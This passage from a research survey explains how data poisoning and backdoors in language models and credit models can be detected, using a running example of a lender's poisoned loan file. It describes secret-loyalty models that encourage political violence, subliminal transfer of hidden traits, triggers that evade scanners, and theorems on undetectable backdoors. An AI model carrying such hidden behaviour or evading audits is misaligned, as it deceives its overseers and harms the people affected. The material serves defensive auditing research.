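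To use this method, the defender needs the model, its training data and an example of the bad behaviour. The need for an example seriously limits the method against backdoors. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions, the best-known version of the method, do not directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on ordinary test inputs. The method becomes more useful once somebody has found the trigger.

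Unfair treatment is a better fit, because an audit can measure the gap without a trigger. But on test records from the lender's poisoned file, the equal opportunity difference was zero, so there would be nothing to trace. Even with correct test labels, removing one of the 40 false labels from the training data would change very little, because the model would still learn from the other 39 to refuse women with career breaks. The defender would have to test removing whole groups of records, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

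High influence also doesn't prove tampering, because a lender's genuine past refusals can widen the gap as much as forged ones. Banerjee and Aarne include tracing behaviour to training data among the tools a developer should have, but they consider data auditing in general significantly underdeveloped.

### Language models that read the data

A language model can read far more text than human reviewers can, and it can detect meaning as well as odd words. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a word count missed a dataset about Israeli dishes designed to plant a hidden behaviour, while a language model told what to look for found all of it. Another language-model judge, also told what to look for, removed all 1,035 examples that contained a hidden code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

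Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a judge that did not know what to look for. They trained models to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, when a user with extreme views wanted to help one particular politician. They then drew 100 random transcripts from each training mix, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. The instructions mentioned neither loyalty nor politics. The last column below is calculated from the poison fraction:

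| Poison fraction | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision | Poisoned transcripts expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | about 12 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | about 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | about 3 |

The counts are so small that the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96% for five hits in seven, and from 1% to 91% for one in three. The top rating also probably missed more than half of the poisoned transcripts.

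The judge did no worse on clean text, raising two false alarms in every sample. Precision fell because there was less poison to find. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged transcript is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable for a fine-tuning file. Even at the lowest poisoned fraction, 100 random transcripts have about a 96% chance of including a poisoned one. Reading the data was also more productive than questioning the trained models. Testers who did not know the politician's name learned almost nothing from questioning them.

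The poisoned transcripts were fairly easy to detect because many of them openly encouraged harm. A judge that reads the lender's file one record at a time would find nothing comparable, since an entry such as "Refused, long career break" is unremarkable. A judge that sees the whole table might notice that the lender refused every woman with a long career break, but it could not tell from the table whether the labels were false.

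### 250 documents among 260 million

Filters face a much harder task in pre-training data, where poison can be extremely rare. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had 260 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, of which 250 were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

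$$\frac{0.99 \times 250}{0.99 \times 250 + 0.001 \times 260{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{248}{260{,}248} \approx 0.1\%.$$

The filter returns about 260,000 false alarms for 248 hits. At one minute each, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to read all the flagged documents.

The developer can instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. This removes only 0.1% of the clean text and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor. The false alarms therefore matter little to a developer who only wants a clean model, but an auditor who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data still has to read at least some of the flagged text.

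However, an outsider can offset deletion by planting more poisoned documents. If they planted 25,000, about 0.01% of the total, this filter would leave 250 in place.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. A language model that Draganov and colleagues used as a general filter wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, a developer would discard about 20 million of the 260 million documents. The false alarms may also be unevenly distributed. Suppose a dialect accounts for 0.1% of all documents, or 260,000. If half of the 260,000 false alarms at the 0.1% rate were in that dialect, the developer would discard half of the documents in it.

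Late training data is easier to check because the files are smaller, while an attacker still needs about the same amount of poison. In a fine-tuning file of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned, the same filter would catch 99 of the poisoned examples and raise about 10 false alarms. Late poison may also matter more, since Souly and colleagues found that further clean pre-training slowly weakened a backdoor. But the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived three stages of clean post-training, so a developer can't ignore the early data.

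Banerjee and Aarne suggest that searching for one specific behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is easier than searching for poison in general. Suppose only a million of the 260 million documents concern that behaviour, and all the poison is among them. The filter would then wrongly flag about 1,000 clean documents while catching the same 248 poisoned ones, and a small team could read everything it flagged in a few days. This approach helps only if the team guesses the right behaviour and the poisoned documents mention it.

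Developers also need to know whether their filter really catches 99% of poisoned samples. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad samples to check that nobody has sabotaged the filter. The result applies only to poison similar to the planted samples.

### Data that looks innocent one example at a time

Filters that judge the meaning of data can't catch tampering when that meaning is harmless. The clearest case is subliminal learning, mentioned earlier, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenter tells a "teacher" model to love cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. A "student" model trained on about 10,000 of these lists then often names the cat as its favourite animal.

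Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. This happens whatever the outputs are about, so removing every mention of cats does not prevent this shift.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) extends the result from numbers to ordinary prose. Student models picked up a preference for dolphins when trained on faithful paraphrases by a teacher model that had it. The preference rose almost as much when the text contradicted it (18 percentage points) as when the text was unrelated (19 points).

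The effect is fragile and requires more than a shared base model. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also required the same opening instructions in the test as in training. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50% of answers with matching instructions and in 13% with none, compared with 9% before training.

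Draganov and colleagues removed the need for a shared base model. They trained students on short, harmless-looking answers to general questions, written by a teacher with a hidden liking for a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Before training, they deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The liking still passed between models from different companies. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after various defences:

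| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10%, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack and the target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrased every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

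Models trained on clean answers almost never named these targets. The informed judge flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, roughly its false-alarm rate on clean data. Paraphrasing cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues call its benefit marginal. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance.

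The failure of the two clustering methods is less informative than it looks, because they search for a small poisoned group within a clean majority, and here every answer was poisoned. The researchers also used representations from a general-purpose language tool, not from the model they had trained on the data. A backdoored version of the attack, with half the data clean, survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

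Mixing poison with clean data can make the poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a student on 5,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to answer in German. Each request came from a user called Michael. The student never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

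Their explanation is that in the poisoned data alone, the name and the task always occur together, so nothing links German to the name rather than to the task. The clean lists show the same task with neither the name nor the German influence, so the model learns to associate that influence with the name. Removing the names eliminated the effect, as did replacing the clean lists with general instruction data.

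Because the backdoor depends on the clean examples as well as the poisoned ones, a defender who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Influence methods face a related problem. The language experiments used two small models, nearly always with LoRA. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of one model's parameters, it learned to answer in German, contrary to what Nief and colleagues' results would suggest. In most runs, however, the behaviour faded with further training.

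In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning attacks. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have since offered one that does not require knowing the hidden trait. The defender needs several different datasets from the same teacher and trains a copy of the base model on each. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should shift the parameters in much the same way every time, while the skills learned from each dataset should vary. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average shift and $S$ measures how the shifts vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

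$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\|S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\|}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks what differs between datasets and leaves what they share. When Egan and colleagues pushed a model far along the resulting direction, it began mentioning the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed its preference for that animal. Removing the right amount of the direction suppressed the preference without harming the model's performance on its task.

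Egan and colleagues tested the method on only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and only on animal preferences. The calculation always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so the defender has to examine what that direction does. The method also assumes that every dataset contains the trait to a similar degree. They have not yet tested whether it would find backdoors or a tendency to treat one group of people worse. Such a tendency might be harder to recognise than a preference for owls, because it would appear only when someone compared the model's decisions across groups.

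## Looking for tampering in the trained model

An auditor who can't see the training data has to look for tampering in the finished model. Some auditors can only send questions and read the answers. Others also have the model's weights (its parameters), and a few have a second, trusted model for comparison. More access allows more methods, but most of these methods find a backdoor only if the auditor tries something close to the trigger.

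### What questions alone can reveal

An auditor with query access can ask a model directly whether it has a hidden goal. The auditor can also write the start of the model's answer and have the model continue it, or have the model write both sides of a conversation. Lamerton and Roger used prepared prompts of this kind on their models that were secretly loyal to one politician.

When the auditor didn't know who the politician was, the detection rate was 0% across about 3,150 responses from seven models. It stayed at 0% even when the auditor knew which situations activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest rate was 17%, or 5 of 30 responses, and many combinations of model and technique still produced no detections.

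The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds many conversations with a model and scores the transcripts. When Petri did not have the politician's name, the tampered models scored close to untampered ones. When it had both the name and the activating situation, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. However, the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so such answers are weak evidence of tampering without an untampered model for comparison.

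An auditor who doesn't know which politician a model was trained to favor can work through a list of names. If each response has a 17% chance of exposing the loyalty once the question names the right politician, 30 independent responses will expose it with a probability of more than 99%. Covering 100 politicians would take 3,000 responses, which is feasible. At a detection rate of 3%, the highest for the models with more diluted poison, the probability that 30 responses expose the loyalty falls to about 60%. The method will probably find nothing if the beneficiary isn't on the list.

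An auditor can also check the explanations a model gives. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) studies language models that classify texts and give a short reason for each classification. If a trigger decides the category, the reason may have little to do with the text. The paper's detector gives an output a higher score when fewer words in the explanation overlap with the input, and the auditor sends outputs with unusually high scores to a human reviewer. With false alarms limited to about 5%, this method beat every other detector tested, across two models, five datasets and four standard attacks.

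When the attacker also trained the model to give plausible explanations, the check became less effective, and a more elaborate version restored only part of that effectiveness. The method also examines one input at a time, so it can stop an input containing the trigger while the model is in use, but it can't clear a model before release unless the auditor already has such an input.

### Working backwards to the trigger

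An auditor with the weights can try to calculate the trigger. Suppose the auditor suspects that some addition $t$ makes a classifier answer $y^*$ whatever the input. The search is for

$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_{t}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i \oplus t),\, y^*\right),$$

where $x_i \oplus t$ is an ordinary input with $t$ added and $\ell$ is low when the model answers $y^*$. The weights let the auditor calculate which changes to $t$ bring the model closer to that answer. If a very small $t$ works on nearly every input, it may be a planted trigger.

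*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises years of work on this approach, known as trigger inversion, for the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. The main alternative, weight analysis, looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had a set of reference models, but it became much less effective on large ones. A lender's small credit model is therefore a better candidate for weight analysis than a chatbot.

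The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut. Finding a trigger therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but the auditor needs other evidence to conclude that someone tampered with it.

The search is much harder for language models. A classifier with ten labels has only ten possible values of $y^*$, while a language model can write almost anything. A language model's input also consists of separate tokens, which the search can't adjust by small amounts. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge for which traditional detection is computationally infeasible.

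### Eight hundred models with known triggers

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor had the weights and knew what behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or trusted comparison model.

The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one famous person. The triggers included a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, words associated with Joe Biden, a style of slang, and a mention of the famous person. Poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training examples, and otherwise 1% or 5%.

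The most successful method was a simple search through a list of candidate triggers. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

These figures don't measure how often an auditor would find an unknown trigger, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. They also inserted the candidates at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. If a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random list of 24,000 has about a 19% chance of containing any particular token. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary with about five times as many runs, but testing every pair of tokens would take more than two trillion.

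Gradient search, which doesn't need such a list, never recovered the trigger. One version starts with five tokens and repeatedly swaps them to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many strings can have this effect on a model with imperfect safety training. The search stops at the first good one it finds, which is usually a general-purpose jailbreak.

The same problem affects the look-up. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a typical random candidate produced harmful answers to 53% of the requests. In a Qwen model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label. The planted trigger ranked first among the candidates for that model, but the ranking was meaningless because almost any string worked. In another Qwen setting, the trigger ranked 345th.

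A high score may therefore show only that the model is easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues argue that this weakness is itself a warning sign. It is a good reason not to deploy the model but weak evidence of tampering, because careless training can cause the same weakness.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they used the weights in another way. For each candidate $c$, they measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the weights and the model's tendency to refuse. They call this quantity $\sigma_1$ and compare it with its value when no candidate is present:

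$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without } c)}.$$

A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes $\rho$ small. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, but its results use 0.80. The filter needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

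Triggers based on a topic were easier to hit by accident. One model that had learned to misbehave on phrases about Joe Biden also misbehaved up to 97% of the time on phrases about Donald Trump or Barack Obama. An auditor who tests phrases about a few prominent politicians might therefore notice the misbehavior without trying Biden.

### What general test scores give away

Hughes and colleagues also compared each backdoored model with a model trained on the same data without the poison. Scores on three general tests, ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, changed by only a few points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by up to 10 points in models with a planted negative tone or a bias against one person, and fell in models backdoored to answer harmful requests.

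An auditor who watches only for falling scores would miss the increases. More seriously, the auditor can see the shift only by comparing the model with its matched clean version, which the auditor in this benchmark is not supposed to have. An honest developer's fine-tuning can also change a TruthfulQA score, so a surprising result is a reason to look further but isn't enough to identify a backdoor.

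### Getting the model to repeat its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid the need for a prepared list by getting candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and these researchers found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned ones especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 settings that control how it picks words.
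2. Find fragments that recur across the outputs, since a trigger appears in many poisoned examples.
3. Put each fragment before ordinary prompts and score its effect inside the model.
4. Take the ten best fragments and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right].$$

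Here $x$ is the fragment, $P$ is a small set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the answer becomes very predictable, and the divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The best candidates are the fragments with the lowest total.

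The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hateful sentence after a trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It found a larger share of the backdoors than two earlier scanners did in every model family used for the comparison.

A backdoor doesn't always need its exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could train the model to ignore such partial triggers.

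Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Its last step does depend on such knowledge to some extent, because they used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. The scanner would need a third measure that compares decisions between groups to detect a lender's model that starts refusing qualified women after a trigger.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data, but in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in one of their own backdoored models. The scanner also targets fixed triggers, so it could miss a trigger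 that is a topic or a writing style, even if the model repeats some of the poisoned data.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor normally doesn't have them. A probe could still be useful for monitoring a deployed model, because users may eventually send the trigger.

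*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress the switch. An auditor may therefore find a feature that detects a trigger without finding a way to disable the backdoor.

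Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the action, then compared these changes with features they could interpret. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Many methods that use a model's internals rely on a backdoor looking abnormal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that it may not. The study covers three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless language-switching triggers during pre-training. For each model, it identifies the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most to the trigger and the ten that mattered most to ordinary French or German.

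The two sets overlapped far more than chance would predict. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads the sets share by the number that appear in at least one set, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Each set had ten heads, so three to six were shared. The trigger appears to use components that the model already uses to write in another language, so a detector that looks for unusual components may find nothing.

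The evidence is less clear for French. Disabling the shared heads disrupted German text but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models had so much French in their training data that they write it by default. They also leave open whether harmful backdoors use ordinary circuits in the same way.

Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of a model, and their results suggest that success depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. When they deleted half the attention heads, the success rate of backdoors for answering harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors for a negative tone were harder to separate from the rest of the model. When the researchers deleted 90% of the components, general knowledge fell to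 the level of guessing, but the negative tone appeared more often than before.

### Adding a trusted comparison model

A trusted model gives the auditor a picture of normal behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt $x$ by

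$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\| h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|,$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$. A high score means that the suspect computes something the imitation didn't learn.

They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model and scored each ranking by how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The ranking for a model that responded to openly racist prompts with sexist content scored 0.78. The method did worst on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble that trigger.

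As in ToxScreen, the researchers influenced which prompts were on the list. Another model wrote most of them without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to include. Some prompts will also rank highest even for a clean model, so someone has to judge whether those prompts reveal anything suspicious.

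In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) compare how readily a suspect model and a clean model accept a new backdoor. They give both models examples with an invented trigger and measure the initial error. If the suspect model's error is lower by more than a set amount, they conclude that it probably already has a backdoor. The paper criticises other defences for depending on clean models, but its own detection step also needs one.

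An attacker who expects a comparison can train the model to resemble a clean one on every input without the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues report that this kind of attack could not hide the backdoor from their method without weakening the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that the amount of weakening depended on what the backdoor made the model do. Under such training, backdoors for answering harmful requests worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under normal training. Backdoors for a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which lost much of their general ability. The experiment measured whether the backdoors still worked, not whether a detector would miss them.

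The choice of comparison model also matters. The developer's own base model is a natural choice when the auditor suspects the fine-tuning data. But if somebody poisoned the pre-training data, the base model may contain the same backdoor, and the comparison could miss it. A model from another developer is less likely to share the backdoor, but it differs from the suspect model in many ways unrelated to tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues' imitation step is meant to remove those differences.

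### When the trigger is a whole task

Sun and colleagues studied poisoning in which the trigger is a type of task. For example, one model had learned to mention Guatemala when a user asked for a short verse, and did so in 87% of its verses. No particular word triggers this behavior, so a trigger-recovery method has no string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 18 such models. It extracted fragments of the planted content from all of them, but prepending a fragment to other prompts didn't activate the planted behavior.

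Sun and colleagues' own method needs only query access, but to both the suspect and its base model. The auditor prepares a list of tasks, 141 in their tests, and compares the two models' probabilities for the next word, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

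$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In a second stage, the method takes the three tasks with the highest average divergence and looks for words or phrases that recur in the suspect model's answers but never occur in the base model's. It reports poisoning if at least 60% of the suspect model's answers to a task contain such a word or phrase.

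The main tests covered 216 poisoned models from two families. Each had learned from 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task among the three with the highest divergence | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Poisoned task correctly reported | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

Across a larger set of 30 clean models, the method flagged one.

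Many of the missed attacks were weak. Sun and colleagues call an attack successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of answers to the chosen task. By that standard, 53 of the Llama attacks succeeded, and the method caught 45 of them. It caught only 11 of the other 55. The detection rate for successful attacks is high partly because the method uses the same 60% threshold. A model that recommends one company's product in 40% of its answers would usually pass, even though the company might still benefit.

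The comparison with the base model was important for avoiding false alarms. When the researchers removed it but specified which task the second stage should examine, that stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models but also raised at least one false alarm on 28 of the 30 clean models.

Access to the weights did not help much. Comparing the models' internal states placed the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the Llama models, compared with 73 using output probabilities. Internal signals did better when the researchers also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks, but an auditor is unlikely to have those.

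The method depends heavily on its list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Rewording the instructions also reduced the number of correct reports in the same run from 55 to 34. An attacker can also avoid detection by varying the content. One attack that rotated between five names for the same thing went undetected because no single name appeared often enough.

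### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods may fix some of these failures, but any method has a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to change an application slightly, for example by altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

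One theorem shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a model from any training procedure so that no efficient auditor limited to sending queries can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a possible digital signature and changes its answer when the signature is valid, which requires a secret key to produce. Someone with the weights, however, might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

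A stronger theorem covers auditors who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular type of network,

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right),$$

in which the trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$ from the data. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. The theorem assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, or regular grids of points, are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers already rely on such problems for encryption that should resist quantum computers. If the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honest one.

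Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple network that uses another common building block, the ReLU. The proof assumes that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard, an assumption that follows from a standard conjecture about finding hidden groups in random graphs.

If their assumptions are true, these theorems mean that no efficient scanner can certify every possible model as free of backdoors. They are most relevant when the auditor distrusts whoever trained the model, which may be the audited company.

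In both constructions, the attacker controls the training program or its random numbers. An attacker who only adds records controls neither, so the constructions do not prove that poisoned training data can create an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think attacks through data would probably be detectable, and cite Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures as a reason. However, the spectral method needs the training data, so it is little help to an auditor without it. The theorem about auditors with full access also concerns very simple networks, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. But no theorem guarantees that a backdoor learned from poisoned data can be found.

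### What a negative search is worth

The value of finding nothing depends on how often the search would have found a backdoor that was there. Let $p$ be the probability of a backdoor before the search, $d$ the detection rate, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. After a search that finds nothing,

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion and uses Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, and suppose for simplicity that it never raises a false alarm:

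| Suspected attack | Detection rate | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, at the rate in the scanner's original test | 88% | 1.3% |
| Fixed trigger, at the rate in Sun and colleagues' test | 50% | 5.3% |
| Poisoning of a whole task | 0% | 10% |

The original test and the repeat used different models, and the repeat used only four, so the true rate for a new model is uncertain. The search gives an auditor no reason to be more or less suspicious of task-level poisoning.

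Running several methods helps only if they miss different backdoors. Three scanners that each find half of all backdoors would together find 87.5% if their failures were independent. But if all three rely on the trigger being a fixed phrase, they will probably all miss a backdoor triggered by a topic.

Auditors can estimate the detection rate by planting backdoors in copies of the model and running the same search on them. For a fairness audit, they should plant backdoors that change decisions for a single group, because Bullwinkel, Hughes, Sun and their colleagues tested other behaviours. Such a trial provides little evidence about backdoors unlike the planted ones, but it can show that a search is too weak to be worth reporting.

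An auditor can sometimes test every possible input. If a lender's form has only ten yes-or-no questions, the auditor can submit all 1,024 combinations once as a man and once as a woman, and see every decision the model can make. But ten number fields with 1,000 possible values each give $10^{30}$ combinations, which is too many to test, and a free-text box gives far more. A lender that wants auditors to be able to rule out hidden behaviour therefore has a reason to keep the model's inputs few and simple.

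## Records, proofs and rules that let an auditor trust the data

A search of the data or the model can miss tampering, so an auditor can also make tampering harder by having the company commit to a fixed version of its data and model before it knows what the auditor will ask. The main tools for this come from cryptography, and they help only if someone outside the company holds part of the evidence.

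### Fixing a dataset with a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A company can therefore commit to a dataset by handing over its hash. This keeps the data secret, but lets anyone who later receives the data check whether they have changed.

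A lender with 10,000 loan records could make a commitment like this:

1. The lender adds a secret random number to each record and hashes the result. Without the random number, an outsider could guess what a record contains and test the guess against the hash.
2. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root.
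3. It gives the auditor the root and the number of records.
4. The auditor draws 1,000 record numbers at random.
5. The lender hands over those records with their random numbers, plus about 14 other hashes for each. The auditor uses these to recompute the root, which will not match if the lender has altered the record since step 3.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) applies the same structure to training logs. The log entries stay private and only the root is public, but anyone who has an entry and its accompanying hashes can check that entry against the root.

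A commitment can reveal only changes made after it. In an earlier example, a lender raised its disparate impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.84 by deleting 1,000 incomplete applications. The auditor would have noticed the missing records if the lender had already committed to the full file, but every check would succeed if the lender committed only after the deletion. A company could also prepare several versions of a file and hand over the root of the one that makes it look best. The auditor should therefore ask for commitments at fixed dates, ideally as the applications come in.

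### A signed log of every change

A commitment fixes a dataset at one moment, but many people and programs change training data before a model learns from them. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that records each change. At every stage, a program hashes all input and output files. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can prove which software is running. The program signs a record of the stage with a key generated inside that environment, and each record includes the hashes of the records before it.

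The records go into an append-only log, where anyone with permission can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. A verifier checks the signatures, compares the files with their expected hashes and follows the chain back to the original data.

Such a log could provide information that is missing from the finished file. If an employee of the lender changed 40 women's labels from approval to refusal, the log would show when the change happened and at which stage of the process. It could also show whether an analyst wrote a clean-up rule before or after seeing the fairness results. But if the false labels were already in the first file the system recorded, the log would just preserve them.

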